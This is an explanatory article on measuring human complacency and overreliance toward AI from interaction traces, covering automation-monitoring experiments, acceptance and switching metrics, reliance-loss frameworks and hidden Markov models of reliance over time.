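# Inferring human complacency toward AI from interaction traces

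## Complacency, trust and reliance, and what a log records

Complacency toward an AI system means checking its outputs less than their error rate and the stakes warrant. The idea comes from research on pilots and cockpit automation, but it now also applies to programmers who accept generated code and clerks who approve drafted letters. Their software can log which outputs they accept, change or reject, and how long they take. An interaction trace is a time-stamped record of what a person did with an AI system and its outputs. Researchers have begun to ask whether they can tell from traces that someone has stopped checking.

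Suppose two reviewers at an insurance company approve replies that an AI system drafts to customers, and each has accepted 50 drafts in a row. One opens the customer's file and compares it with every draft, while the other presses the accept button without reading. Their accept logs look identical, and both have an acceptance rate (the share of AI outputs that a person accepts, right or wrong) of 100%. If all 50 drafts were correct, an auditor could not tell the reviewers apart even by rereading every letter. Even if the system gets one draft in 50 wrong, 50 consecutive drafts will all be correct about 36% of the time (0.98 to the 50th power).

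### Four words that come apart

Trust is a person's attitude toward the AI, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is the behaviour of using or following the AI's output, whether or not that is wise. Overreliance is following the output when it is wrong.

People can rely on a tool without trusting it, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, their review of studies of AI-assisted decisions. A nurse may think poorly of a triage tool that her hospital requires her to use, yet follow it all night. Conversely, an accountant who thinks highly of a tool may still redo its sums by hand because a mistake would be expensive. Workload, self-confidence and the risk of the task affect reliance alongside trust, according to *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022). *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim,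 Collins and colleagues, 2025) adds the wish to save time and curiosity about what the system can do.

Overreliance and complacency can also occur separately on any single output. A lawyer who looks up every case in an AI-drafted brief and reads the judgments, but misses that a later court overturned one of them, has overrelied without being complacent. The insurance reviewer who never reads the letters is complacent, if they matter enough to need reading, but has not overrelied, because all 50 drafts were right. Over time the two tend to go together, because unchecked errors get through. Someone who accepts spelling corrections with little scrutiny relies heavily on the tool but may still be checking enough, though how much checking is enough is disputed.

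The literature doesn't distinguish these terms this sharply, which matters when comparing numbers from different papers. Ibrahim and colleagues define overreliance as adopting a wrong output, or delegating to a system when one should not. But to count overreliance in a database of 1,339 AI incidents, they looked for cases where people relied on AI "without adequate verification, supervision, or critical evaluation", which is close to what complacency means here. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) classes complacency as a form of overtrust, and therefore as an attitude.

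### The monitoring experiments

Aviation used the term "complacency" before it had a way to measure it. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System used the term as a code for classifying aircraft incidents, and its manual defined it in 1976 as self-satisfaction that may lead to poor vigilance, based on "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". The definition combines a feeling (self-satisfaction), a behaviour (poor vigilance) and a belief (that the system's state is satisfactory).

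A group led by the psychologist Raja Parasuraman linked complacency to a measurable consequence. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments with 40 people in all. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a report for the US Navy, had already described the main one.

In that experiment, 24 adults used a simple flight simulation with three simultaneous tasks. They kept a target centred with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks by hand, while a program monitored four gauges. A gauge's pointer drifted off centre sixteen times in every ten-minute block. Normally the program detected the drift, lit a red warning and fixed the fault within four seconds. When it missed a fault, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the drift and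 press the right key.

The program's reliability stayed constant for one group. It caught 14 of the 16 faults (87.5%) for half of that group and 9 of 16 (56.25%) for the rest. For the other group, its reliability alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. The experimenters told everyone to concentrate on steering and fuel, but they also said that the program was not completely reliable and that participants had to catch whatever it missed. Each person did twelve blocks over four sessions, and the experimenters switched the program off for the last two blocks.

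The groups did not differ significantly in the first block. In each of the next eleven, the constant-reliability group caught significantly fewer of the program's misses. The alternating-reliability group's detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant-reliability group's stayed low. The constant-reliability group improved once the program had stopped working, but never reached the other group's level.

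The controls make complacency a better explanation than most of its rivals. Both groups had found faults equally well when they monitored by hand, and they reacted equally fast. The better monitors steered and managed fuel no worse than the others, so they had not shifted effort away from those tasks. In the 1993 paper, Parasuraman and colleagues also reported that when the gauges were the only task, detection was very efficient and the pattern of reliability made no difference, so people were able to see the faults but missed them when other work competed for their attention.

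Oddly, whether the program caught 56% or 87.5% of faults made no significant difference to how well people in the constant group detected the ones it missed. Detection seems to have depended on whether reliability varied and hardly at all on how high it was. By the definition used here, people with the less reliable program were therefore more complacent, because they watched no better even though it left them seven faults to find in each block instead of two.

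The study was small, and its scores describe groups better than individuals. A participant whose program caught 14 of the 16 faults in a block had only two left to catch, so their score for that block could only be 0, 50 or 100%. The study also had advantages that no workplace log has. The experimenters had scripted every fault, so they knew when the automation was wrong. They also told participants what to check, and participants pressed a key whenever they caught a fault. An insurance reviewer with a correct draft presses the same button whether they read it carefully or not at all.

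Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, later shifted the explanation toward attention, which they gave a central part in both complacency and automation bias. They treated the two as overlapping phenomena. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a decision aid instead of searching for information oneself. It produces errors of omission, in which the person misses a problem the aid didn't flag, and errors of commission, in which the person follows the aid's bad advice. Both complacency and automation bias occur in experts as well as beginners. They concluded that simple practice does not remove complacency and that training or instructions do not prevent automation bias.

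If attention is the mechanism, complacency depends more on the other demands of a person's work at the time than on their character. A reviewer might check the AI's output well at nine o'clock and badly at eleven because the phone started ringing, even though their opinion of the AI hadn't changed. The AI tool's log would include what they accepted in both hours, but not the phone calls.

### What goes into a log

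Depending on the product, a log can record accepts, edits, overrides (where the person substitutes their own answer), undos, ignored outputs, timings and settings changes. Real logs are messier than this list suggests, and some of the mess is directly relevant to complacency.

According to Anthropic's documentation, whenever its coding agent, Claude Code, wants to run a command or edit a file, the software records "accept" or "reject" and the source of the decision. The source may be a person who clicked "Yes" at a prompt or a rule in the settings, in which case no person saw the request. If someone in an interactive session grants permission for the rest of the session, every later action under that grant is logged as an automatic accept. An analyst who ignores the source field would count each of these accepts as a separate human approval. A separate record, written after each action finishes,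 always says "accept" because rejected actions never run, so an acceptance rate computed from these records alone would be 100% for every user.

When optional tracing is on, Claude Code also records how long each permission request waited for an answer. It logs changes of permission mode too, so an analyst can see when a user switched to a setting that requires fewer approvals. By default, it does not log the text of prompts or responses.

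Definitions of logged behavior differ between products. GitHub counts a suggestion from its Copilot assistant as accepted when the user applies it, inserts it or clicks the Copy button, but not when the user selects the text and presses Ctrl+C. In its reports on automated code review, GitHub labels a user "passive" if Copilot reviewed their code and they neither asked for the review nor applied any of its suggestions. Such a user may have ignored the review, or may have read all of it and disagreed.

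These logs don't record reading or thought, and they miss checks that people make elsewhere, such as running a test in another window, asking a colleague or looking at the paper file. More intrusive recording captures more of this activity, but not all of it. *Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) recorded every keystroke and mouse action of 40 freelance developers, with a screenshot at each action. A developer who spent two minutes reading the generated code line by line, without touching the keyboard or mouse, would have produced a gap in the recording much like that of a developer who was away from the desk.

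### From event to reliance to complacency

An accept event is evidence of a person's reliance only if a person made the choice and the AI's output affected it. The source field in a log like Claude Code's can show who or what made the choice. The output's effect is harder to establish because it depends on the reviewer's unaided judgement, meaning what she would have decided without seeing the output, and people often would have agreed with the AI anyway. If she would have written the same letter herself, accepting the draft saved her typing but doesn't show that she deferred to the AI. Raees and Papangelis raise this objection to measuring reliance by agreement, which does not show how the advice influenced the person.

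In longer work, the missing comparison is the whole course of action a user would have taken without AI. Padmakumar and colleagues argue that accept-or-reject measures are inadequate for such work, because one programmer may hand over an entire task while another splits it up and verifies each part, and both may end with similar code. They instead reconstruct the work as a sequence of *n* steps and have a language model estimate *m*, the number of steps an average user would have needed without AI. The offloading score is the fraction of steps saved, (*m* − *n*)/*m*, so taking six steps instead of ten would score 0.4.

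To test the score, the researchers gave half of the developers one hour for a programming task and the other half four hours, because time pressure is known to increase reliance. The average score was 0.451 in the one-hour group and 0.308 in the four-hour group, a significant difference (p = 0.018). A simpler measure, the share of AI-written code that developers kept, was 0.152 in the one-hour group and 0.052 in the four-hour group, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.072). That is weaker evidence against the simpler measure than it sounds, because the share was still nearly three times as high in the one-hour group, and each group had only 20 people. The score also compares each developer with an average user, so an expert who would have needed few steps alone and a novice who would have needed many can get the same result.

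Distinguishing overreliance from reliance requires knowing which outputs were wrong. A failed test may reveal bad code within minutes, but the problems with a bad letter may surface months later or never. One way to get this information is to plant errors, which means inserting known mistakes to see whether the person catches them.

To judge whether a person is complacent, an analyst has to estimate how much she checked. This is a latent state, meaning that nobody observes it and it has to be inferred from behaviour. The analyst also needs a standard for how much checking the situation called for, which depends on how often this kind of output is wrong and how serious a mistake would be. Neither of these is a fact about the person, so if a new version of the AI made a tenth as many errors, a reviewer who had counted as complacent could count as sensible without changing what she does.

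Padmakumar and colleagues have data on how heavy reliance can mislead at this step. After the task they asked each developer ten questions about how their own code worked. Higher offloading scores generally went with poorer understanding. But one cluster of developers combined moderate-to-high scores with high understanding, and these people had been using the AI to learn about unfamiliar parts of the task. An alarm set to go off at a high score would have flagged them. (The quiz measured understanding, which is related to checking but is not the same thing.)

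### Who wants the estimate, and which errors they can live with

The most direct use is to warn the person. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* recounts that after a test vehicle under automated control killed a pedestrian, US accident investigators named automation complacency as a major factor and recommended that makers of automated vehicles monitor whether their drivers are paying attention. A mistaken warning is only briefly annoying, so a warning system can tolerate quite a few of them. But people stop heeding alarms that keep going off for nothing, and false warnings can outnumber correct ones when complacency is uncommon. Suppose that 5 reviewers in 100 are complacent in a given hour, and that a detector flags 80% of them and 10% of everyone else. It will issue four correct warnings and nine or ten false ones.

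Software could also act on the estimate automatically, for example by hiding the AI's answer until the person has entered their own. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) names real-time detection and adaptive mitigation of this sort as the future use of its findings. A false alarm would slow a careful person down on every task until the estimate was corrected. The new interface would also change the behaviour used for the next estimate, so an early mistake may take a long time to correct.

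Researchers and managers who study a whole population can tolerate a lot of random error about individuals because it averages out, but systematic error remains. If experienced programmers copy code with Ctrl+C and newcomers click the Copy button, GitHub's count will show newcomers accepting more code, however many people it covers.

Errors in inferring complacency matter most when the inference is used to audit human review. Many organisations have a person approve what an AI system does, and want evidence that the person actually reviewed it. Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, a guide for companies that use its Cowork agent, explains that the log records whether a user approved each action, a user rejected it, or it started automatically under existing permissions. Such a log can prove that nobody reviewed an action, but it is much weaker evidence that somebody did,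 because an unread approval and a careful one produce the same entry. An auditor who misreads the log could falsely accuse a named employee of complacency, or certify a review that never took place. Organisations have less reason to look for the second error.

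## What acceptance and override rates can show

Acceptance and override rates are the easiest figures to compute from an interaction trace. The rates an analyst can compute depend on which of four facts she has about each decision: the AI's answer, the person's final answer, the correct answer and the person's unaided judgement. A workplace log usually holds the AI's answer and the person's final one. Someone has to establish the correct answer separately, and the unaided judgement is recorded only if the person entered it before seeing the AI's answer.

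| Measure | Formula | Needs the correct answer? | Needs the unaided judgement? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acceptance rate | final answers that match the AI's ÷ all decisions | No | No |
| Overreliance rate | wrong AI answers accepted ÷ wrong AI answers | Yes | No |
| Underreliance rate | right AI answers rejected ÷ right AI answers | Yes | No |
| Switch fraction | switches to the AI's answer ÷ initial disagreements | No | Yes |
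| Weight of advice | (final − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate) | No | Yes, as a number |
| Relative AI reliance | switches to the AI's right answer ÷ cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI right | Yes | Yes |
| Relative self-reliance | right first answers kept ÷ cases where the person was right at first and the AI wrong | Yes | Yes |

Several of these formulas appear in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), a study of how overestimating one's own competence affects reliance on AI. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) lists most of the formulas and their weaknesses. Experimenters often call the acceptance rate the "agreement fraction" because their participants give an answer instead of pressing an accept button.

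### Splitting the rates by whether the AI was right

Suppose an AI system recommends paying or refusing 100 insurance claims and gets 90 of them right. A clerk accepts 85 of the 90 right recommendations and 6 of the 10 wrong ones. Her acceptance rate is 91%, her underreliance rate is about 6% (5 of 90) and her overreliance rate is 60% (6 of 10). Her detection rate, the share of AI errors she catches, is therefore 40%.

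If *p* is the AI's accuracy, the three rates fit together like this:

acceptance rate = *p* × (1 − underreliance rate) + (1 − *p*) × overreliance rate

When the AI is usually right, its errors have very little effect on the acceptance rate. The clerk's rate would have been 85% if she had caught all ten errors and 95% if she had caught none. With a system that errs once in 50 outputs, that difference would be only two percentage points. If the clerk also became slightly fussier about the wording of good outputs, that could hide the difference completely.

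Scores that pool right and wrong advice have the same weakness. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding plain-language explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that was not significant.

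*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) found something similar on hard questions that GPT-5-mini was unsure about. Showing people the model's two most likely answers, with short explanations, raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI's suggestion was correct, but where it was wrong the gain was only 5.3 points and not significant. Someone who looked only at the overall improvement could easily conclude that people had become better at checking.

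The names of these rates aren't standard. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, of which 13 reported a measure of overreliance and 8 a measure of underreliance. They set out three conventions for labelling the outcomes. If a person starts with a wrong answer, sees a wrong answer from the AI and finishes with a wrong answer, one convention counts this as over-reliance, another leaves it out, and another calls it "detrimental reliance". If the same person switches from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, the labels are "appropriate reliance", "correct AI reliance" and, confusingly, "beneficial over-reliance".

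### Asking for an answer first

In 20 of the 22 experiments, participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's and could then revise it, so their unaided judgement was observable. If the clerk initially disagreed with the AI on 20 claims and changed to its answer on 8, her switch fraction is 40%. The switch fraction leaves out claims on which they agreed from the start because, as *Knowing About Knowing* points out, such cases don't clearly signal reliance.

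The weight of advice is a similar measure for numerical estimates. If a surveyor first estimates a repair at $10,000, the AI says $14,000 and the surveyor settles on $13,000, the weight of advice is 3,000/4,000, or 0.75. It is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice. Campagner and colleagues give the formula with absolute values, which would also produce 0.75 if the surveyor responded to the advice by lowering the estimate to $7,000, so it is safer to keep the signs. For yes-or-no decisions, the measure only shows whether the person switched.

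Neither measure distinguishes good switches from bad ones. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures that do. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, among those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their own answer, among those where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. Someone who always chose the correct answer in these cases would score 1 on both.

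Schemmer and colleagues tested two measures, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person saw 16 reviews, chosen so that the AI was wrong on half. When the AI gave no explanations, relative AI reliance averaged 29.59% and relative self-reliance 71.87%. The researchers took the high self-reliance as a sign that participants could tell when the advice was wrong.

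The numbers also fit a less flattering reading, in which participants could barely tell good advice from bad. There were only two possible answers, so a participant who abandoned a right first answer must have switched to the AI's wrong one. This happened in about 28% of the cases where the participant was right and the AI was wrong. When the AI was right and the participant was wrong, participants switched about 30% of the time. People who switched at random in 29% of disagreements would have produced almost the same two scores. Participants' unaided accuracy was only 55.5%, not far above guessing, so it would be surprising if they had been good at spotting bad advice. When the AI highlighted the words that had influenced its verdict, participants switched about 39% of the time when it was right and 31% when it was wrong, which hints at some ability to tell the cases apart.

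The example shows why the two measures need to be reported together, since a general reluctance to switch raises relative self-reliance and lowers relative AI reliance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports the reverse pattern. Example-based explanations raised relative AI reliance by somewhere between 0.3% and 32.9% compared with explanations that pointed to features of the case. They also lowered relative self-reliance by somewhere between 1.0% and 24.6% compared with no explanation. If only relative AI reliance had been reported, the example-based explanations would have looked successful.

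Schemmer and colleagues' pair of measures leaves out every case in which the person and the AI agreed at first, including those where both were wrong. This makes sense for testing whether the AI misled someone, but an audit also needs to count shared errors because they still reach the customer. The overreliance rate includes these errors, which relative self-reliance omits.

The cases that relative self-reliance counts can also be scarce. In the baseline data of Xu and colleagues, people were right and GPT-5-mini was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, even with several people's answers pooled. At that rate, 100 decisions would include about nine relevant cases, and there would be fewer with a more accurate AI.

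### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates how often a person follows an AI's advice from how well they choose when to follow it. This distinction reconciles two experimental results that seem to conflict. People with an AI adviser often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should have followed it more. Yet when researchers count the mistakes, most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that people should have followed it less.

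Reliance can be defined as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own, which is the same measure as the switch fraction. The appropriate level is that of a perfectly rational decision-maker with the same information about each case. A person over-relies if they are above that level and under-relies if they are below it, regardless of how particular decisions turn out.

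To put a price on the mistakes, Guo and colleagues compare four scores:

- *R*₀ is the score from always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is better.
- *R* is the best score that anyone could expect by choosing between the two answers case by case.
- *Rᵐ* is the best score available to someone who follows the AI exactly as often as this person does but picks the ideal cases for it.
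- *B* is the person's actual score.

Reliance loss is (*R* − *Rᵐ*)/(*R* − *R*₀), and discrimination loss is (*Rᵐ* − *B*)/(*R* − *R*₀).

Suppose a clerk and an AI disagree on 100 claims, of which the AI is right on 60 and the clerk on 40, and the files contain enough information to tell which. A perfect judge would get all 100 right, 40 more than someone who always followed the AI. A clerk who switches to the AI's answer on 60 claims chosen at random has the appropriate reliance level but gets 52 right on average. Her reliance loss is zero and her discrimination loss is 48/40, or 1.2, so she would have done better by following the AI every time. A colleague switches on 80 claims, including all 60 where the AI is right, and gets 80 right. He over-relies on the AI, so his reliance loss is 0.5, but his discrimination loss is zero. Someone who looked only at switching rates would worry about him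 rather than her, even though he gets 28 more claims right.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed data from three earlier experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues gave people law-school admission questions and an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the AI's explanations hadn't helped because they made people rely on it too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the shortfall in their performance came from following it on the wrong questions. In a hotel-review experiment by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than the participants that even perfect judgement about when to follow it would barely have beaten following it every time.

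Campagner and colleagues object that the reliance level ignores the rejection of wrong advice, which is half of what matters. That is true of the reliance level alone, but a person who accepts wrong advice and rejects right advice will show a large discrimination loss. A more serious problem is how much information the method requires. An analyst needs the correct answers and unaided judgements, and must also estimate how well an ideal judge could have done from the details of each case. When every case is different, Guo and colleagues can only give upper and lower bounds for this figure.

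They also assume that the person consults the AI and forms her own view. They warn that if she anchors on the AI's answer without thinking, the measurement of reliance becomes inaccurate. Someone who has stopped checking is likely to anchor in this way.

### Agreement that would have happened anyway

Outside experiments, people rarely record their own answer before seeing the AI's, because the tool is usually meant to save them that work. Without that record, when the final answer matches the AI's, the log doesn't show whether the person followed the AI or reached the same answer independently.

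Campagner and colleagues applied their measures to four studies in which doctors gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's and then gave a final one. Final diagnoses matched the AI's in 71% to 81% of cases, depending on the study. The studies with the least and the most AI influence had nearly the same rate of agreement. Twelve radiologists reading knee scans agreed with the AI in 71% of their final diagnoses, and seven orthopaedists looking for spinal fractures on X-rays did so in 72%. But the radiologists had switched to the AI's answer in only 3% of all their decisions, compared with 19% for the orthopaedists.

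The researchers' influence index is the chance-corrected agreement between the final diagnosis and the AI's, minus the same figure for the first diagnosis. It was about zero for the radiologists and 0.27 for the orthopaedists. The 0.27 is rough because the X-ray study had only 84 decisions (seven doctors, twelve images), but the acceptance rates showed no sign of a difference.

Splitting the rate by whether the AI was right doesn't remove the ambiguity. In another of the studies, 21 medical professionals interpreted heart traces with an AI that was wrong on 30% of them. Of the final answers that agreed with the AI, 27% were wrong. Since 79% of answers agreed with it, about 21% of all answers repeated an AI error, which makes the overreliance rate about 71%. That looks like alarming deference. But participants had switched to the AI's answer in only 10% of their decisions, mostly when it was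 right, so most of the repeated errors must have been mistakes that they had already made themselves. (These measures treat every answer as simply right or wrong, so two different misreadings of a trace may count as agreement.)

Researchers studying only groups can use a control group when they don't have people's first answers. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares people who saw the AI's advice with people who judged the same cases without it. If 40% of the control group disagrees with the AI on a case, but only 10% of the advised group does, the advice seems to have persuaded 30 of every 40 people who would otherwise have disagreed, an acceptance rate of 75%. The paper averages these rates separately for right and wrong advice. When the whole control group already agrees with the AI, it sets the rate to zero, which treats a case with no evidence as if people had refused the advice. Because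 the method compares groups, it can't identify which individuals follow the AI blindly.

### Estimating the answer a person never gave

Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, built a statistical model that estimates each person's switching probability, the chance that they adopt the AI's answer when their unaided judgement differs from it. The person doesn't have to answer before seeing the AI's answer on the decisions the analyst wants to interpret, but does have to make some other decisions without the AI.

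The model starts with those unaided decisions. As in the statistics of school testing, each person has a skill and each item has a difficulty. If *q* is the person's chance of answering the item correctly alone, then

log(*q*/(1 − *q*)) = sharpness × skill − difficulty

where "sharpness" (the usual term is discrimination) describes how strongly an item separates skilled people from unskilled ones. With a sharpness of 1, a person of skill 1 has a 73% chance on an item of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2.

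The model uses these estimates to predict how the person would have answered alone on the items where she did see the AI's answer. She would have chosen the correct answer with probability *q*. Tejeda and colleagues assume that her mistakes would have been spread evenly over the other options, so with *L* options she would have picked any particular wrong one with probability *w* = (1 − *q*)/(*L* − 1). The model also predicts how confident she would have been (low, medium or high).

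Next comes the effect of the advice. If her unaided answer would have matched the AI's, she keeps it. If not, she switches with probability *s*. Her chance of ending up with the AI's answer is therefore

*q* + (1 − *q*)*s* when the AI is right, and *w* + (1 − *w*)*s* when it is wrong.

The first term in each expression is agreement that would have happened anyway, and the second is agreement the AI caused. Suppose a person has a 60% chance of recognising certain images alone, and gives the AI's answer on 80% of them when it is right. Her agreement rose by 20 of the 40 points between 60% and 100%, so *s* is 0.5.

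The full model gives each person a separate *s* for every combination of three levels of the person's confidence and four levels of the AI's confidence. That is a lot to estimate for one person, so Tejeda and colleagues treat individuals as variations on a common pattern, and someone with little data gets an estimate close to the group's. They also fit the model in two stages, and in the second they use the most probable unaided answer as if they had observed it. This simplifies the computation but probably makes the final estimates look more certain than they are.

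### Two clerks with the same acceptance rate

A simplified version of the model, with two options and one switching probability per person, shows how much an acceptance rate can hide. An AI system recommends paying or refusing 1,000 claims and is right on 900 of them. Two clerks each accept 900 of its recommendations. Working alone, the stronger clerk would be right 95% of the time and the weaker one 70%. For now, the example treats their mistakes as independent of the AI's.

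Working alone, the stronger clerk would have agreed with the AI on 860 claims (855 where both were right and 5 where both were wrong) and disagreed on 140. To reach 900 acceptances, she must have switched to the AI's answer on 40 of those 140, a switching probability of about 0.29. The weaker clerk would have agreed with the AI on 660 claims and disagreed on 340. To reach 900, he must have switched on 240 of those 340, a probability of about 0.71.

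| | Stronger clerk | Weaker clerk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy alone | 95% | 70% |
| Acceptance rate | 90% | 90% |
| Switching probability | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Share of the AI's errors accepted | 32% | 79% |
| Accuracy with the AI | 93.6% | 84.1% |

The stronger clerk would have made 5 of the AI's 100 errors herself, and she accepts another 27 because of the AI's advice. The weaker clerk would have made 30 himself and accepts another 49 because of the advice. An acceptance log would show no difference between them, though he lets through 79 errors to her 32.

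The weaker clerk under-relies on the AI by the definition of Guo and colleagues, so it would be premature to call him complacent. The AI is right on 270 of the 340 claims where he disagrees with it. If he can't tell which those are, he would do best to switch every time, which would raise his accuracy from 84.1% to the AI's 90%. The stronger clerk is right in 95 of her 140 disagreements, so if she can't tell the cases apart either, she should never switch. She over-relies, and the AI's help has lowered her accuracy from 95% to 93.6%. The weaker clerk may need better information in the claim files or more training, and a warning to trust the AI less could make his decisions worse.

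These results assume that human and AI errors are unrelated, but difficult claims tend to be difficult for both. Suppose that 20 of the stronger clerk's 50 errors coincide with the AI's, instead of 5. She would then have agreed with the AI on 890 claims without switching, and 10 switches in the other 110 would account for her acceptance rate. Her switching probability would be 0.09 instead of 0.29, even though the log would be the same. Steyvers and Kumar (2024) also stress this correlation in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, but because combining human and AI judgements helps less when their errors overlap more.

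The full model partly addresses this problem by giving each item its own difficulty, but it still spreads a person's mistakes evenly over the wrong options. If people and the AI both tend to mistake a blurred dog for a bear, the model will count some of that shared confusion as switching.

### How well the estimates held up

Tejeda and colleagues tested the model on a task in which participants identified the object in a distorted photograph, choosing from 16 possible answers such as chair, bear or bicycle. The researchers trained three versions of an image classifier so that one was less accurate than people on average, one about as accurate and one more accurate. Each participant worked with only one version and learned the correct answer after every image.

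One group of 60 people saw the AI's advice together with the image. They classified 256 images, and the researchers turned the AI off for a quarter of them to get the unaided answers the model needs. A separate group of 75 people classified 192 images each, answering once before they saw the advice and again afterward, so the researchers could count changed answers directly.

The switching probabilities inferred for the first group followed the same pattern as the switches observed in the second. People switched most when their own confidence was low and the AI's was high, and switched more often to the answers of the more accurate classifiers. Tejeda and colleagues describe the match as qualitative and acknowledge some quantitative differences. They also tested the model on decisions they had not used to fit it. It reproduced the main trends but somewhat underestimated how much the AI improved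 people's accuracy.

This is good evidence that the model can recover a group's strategy from decisions people made while they could see the advice. It is weaker evidence about individuals, because nobody took part in both versions of the experiment. The researchers never compared a person's inferred switching probability with that person's observed switches. An employer would need that comparison before using the estimate to judge an employee.

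The participants were also unusually good at using advice. Tejeda and colleagues compared each group's average strategy with randomly generated strategies, and it beat 97%, 87% and 92% of them for the three classifiers. A few individuals did badly, but no group had stopped checking, so the experiment couldn't show whether the model would detect one that had.

Having 16 options also made the inference easier. Someone with a 60% chance of being right alone would pick any given wrong label less than 3% of the time, so if she gives the same wrong answer as the AI, she almost certainly took it from the AI. With only two options, she would have given that wrong answer herself 40% of the time, so each accepted error is much weaker evidence that she copied the AI. Many workplace decisions, such as whether to pay a claim or approve a change, have two options.

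### What an employer would need

To use this model, a company would have to turn the AI off for some of the work. It could instead ask people to answer before they see the AI's advice, but that adds time to every decision and may change how they use the advice. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who answered before seeing the AI's prediction had a lower reliance loss than those who saw it straight away, and a slightly higher discrimination loss. Tejeda and colleagues, however, found no evidence that the order affected final accuracy. With the three classifiers, accuracy was 57%, 62% and 68% for people who saw the advice straight away, and 56%, 61% and 65% for those who answered first.

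The company would also need to know the correct answers and have several people handle the same items. In the experiment, about 15 people answered a typical image unaided, so the researchers could estimate its difficulty. Insurance claims don't get repeated assessments like that. An analyst could try to predict a claim's difficulty from its type and size, but Tejeda and colleagues didn't test this. The model also doesn't apply to a drafted letter, because there is no short list of possible answers.

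The model also assumes that people of equal overall skill are equally likely to get a given claim right. If two clerks were both right 80% of the time, but one knew cars and the other medicine, the model would predict that they do equally well on a car claim of a given difficulty. When the car specialist kept agreeing with correct recommendations on car claims, the model would count some of the agreement that came from her expertise as deference to the AI.

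Even an accurate switching probability doesn't show whether someone checked the AI's answer. A clerk who never opens the files will have a value close to 1, but so will one who studies every file, forms an opinion and then decides that the AI probably knows better. The breakdown by confidence might help to separate them. Someone who is forming her own judgements should give way less often on the claims she finds easy, whereas someone who isn't looking should accept the AI's answer equally often on easy and hard ones. An equal acceptance rate would be a more specific warning sign than a high average, though timing and keystroke data might reveal a lack of checking more directly.

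The estimate also describes a session as a whole. Tejeda and colleagues did not model how a person's strategy develops from one decision to the next, so a clerk who checked every claim in the morning and none in the afternoon would get intermediate values that describe neither period.

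## Models that track a hidden state of reliance over time

A person's reliance on AI can change during the day. For example, a clerk might check every claim in the morning and none in the afternoon. Analysts usually represent such changes with a hidden Markov model, which assumes that at each decision the person is in one of a few states, such as high or low reliance. They infer the hidden state from the sequence of accepted and overridden outputs.

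### How the model works

The simplest version needs three sets of numbers:

- the chance that the person starts in each state
- the chance that she stays in her state, or leaves it, between one decision and the next
- the chance that she accepts an output in each state

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current one. In the simplest version, someone who has been in the high-reliance state for three hours is as likely to leave it as someone who entered it a moment ago.

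Suppose a clerk accepts 95% of outputs in the high-reliance state and 60% in the low-reliance state. Between decisions she has a 90% chance of staying in the same state, so she stays in each state for ten decisions on average. The analyst doesn't know which state she starts in and gives each a probability of 50%.

The clerk accepts the first recommendation. Acceptance is more common in the high state, so Bayes' rule raises the probability of that state:

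0.5 × 0.95 ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60) = 0.61

Before the next decision she may change state. She will be in the high state if she was there and stayed, or if she was in the low state and moved:

0.61 × 0.9 + 0.39 × 0.1 = 0.59

She then overrides the second recommendation, which happens 5% of the time in the high state and 40% of the time in the low state:

0.59 × 0.05 ÷ (0.59 × 0.05 + 0.41 × 0.40) = 0.15

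The override moves the estimate much further than the acceptance did, because an override is eight times as likely in the low state as in the high one, while an acceptance is only about 1.6 times as likely in the high state as in the low one. The clerk would have to accept three recommendations in a row to bring the estimate back above one half. If she kept accepting them, the estimate would level off at about 0.85, because there is always a chance that she has just changed state. The two insurance reviewers who each accepted 50 drafts in a row would end up at 0.85, although one read every letter and the other read none.

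In practice the analyst has to estimate these probabilities from the log, usually with expectation-maximisation. This method starts from guesses and alternates between two steps. The expectation step uses the current guesses to calculate how likely the person was to be in each state at each decision, given everything she did before and afterward. The maximisation step treats those probabilities as fractional counts. If the low-state probabilities add up to 200, and 120 of that comes from decisions where she accepted, the new estimate of the probability of acceptance in that state is 120/200, or 0.60. The two steps repeat until the fit stops improving. The result can depend on the initial guesses, so it is wise to try several.

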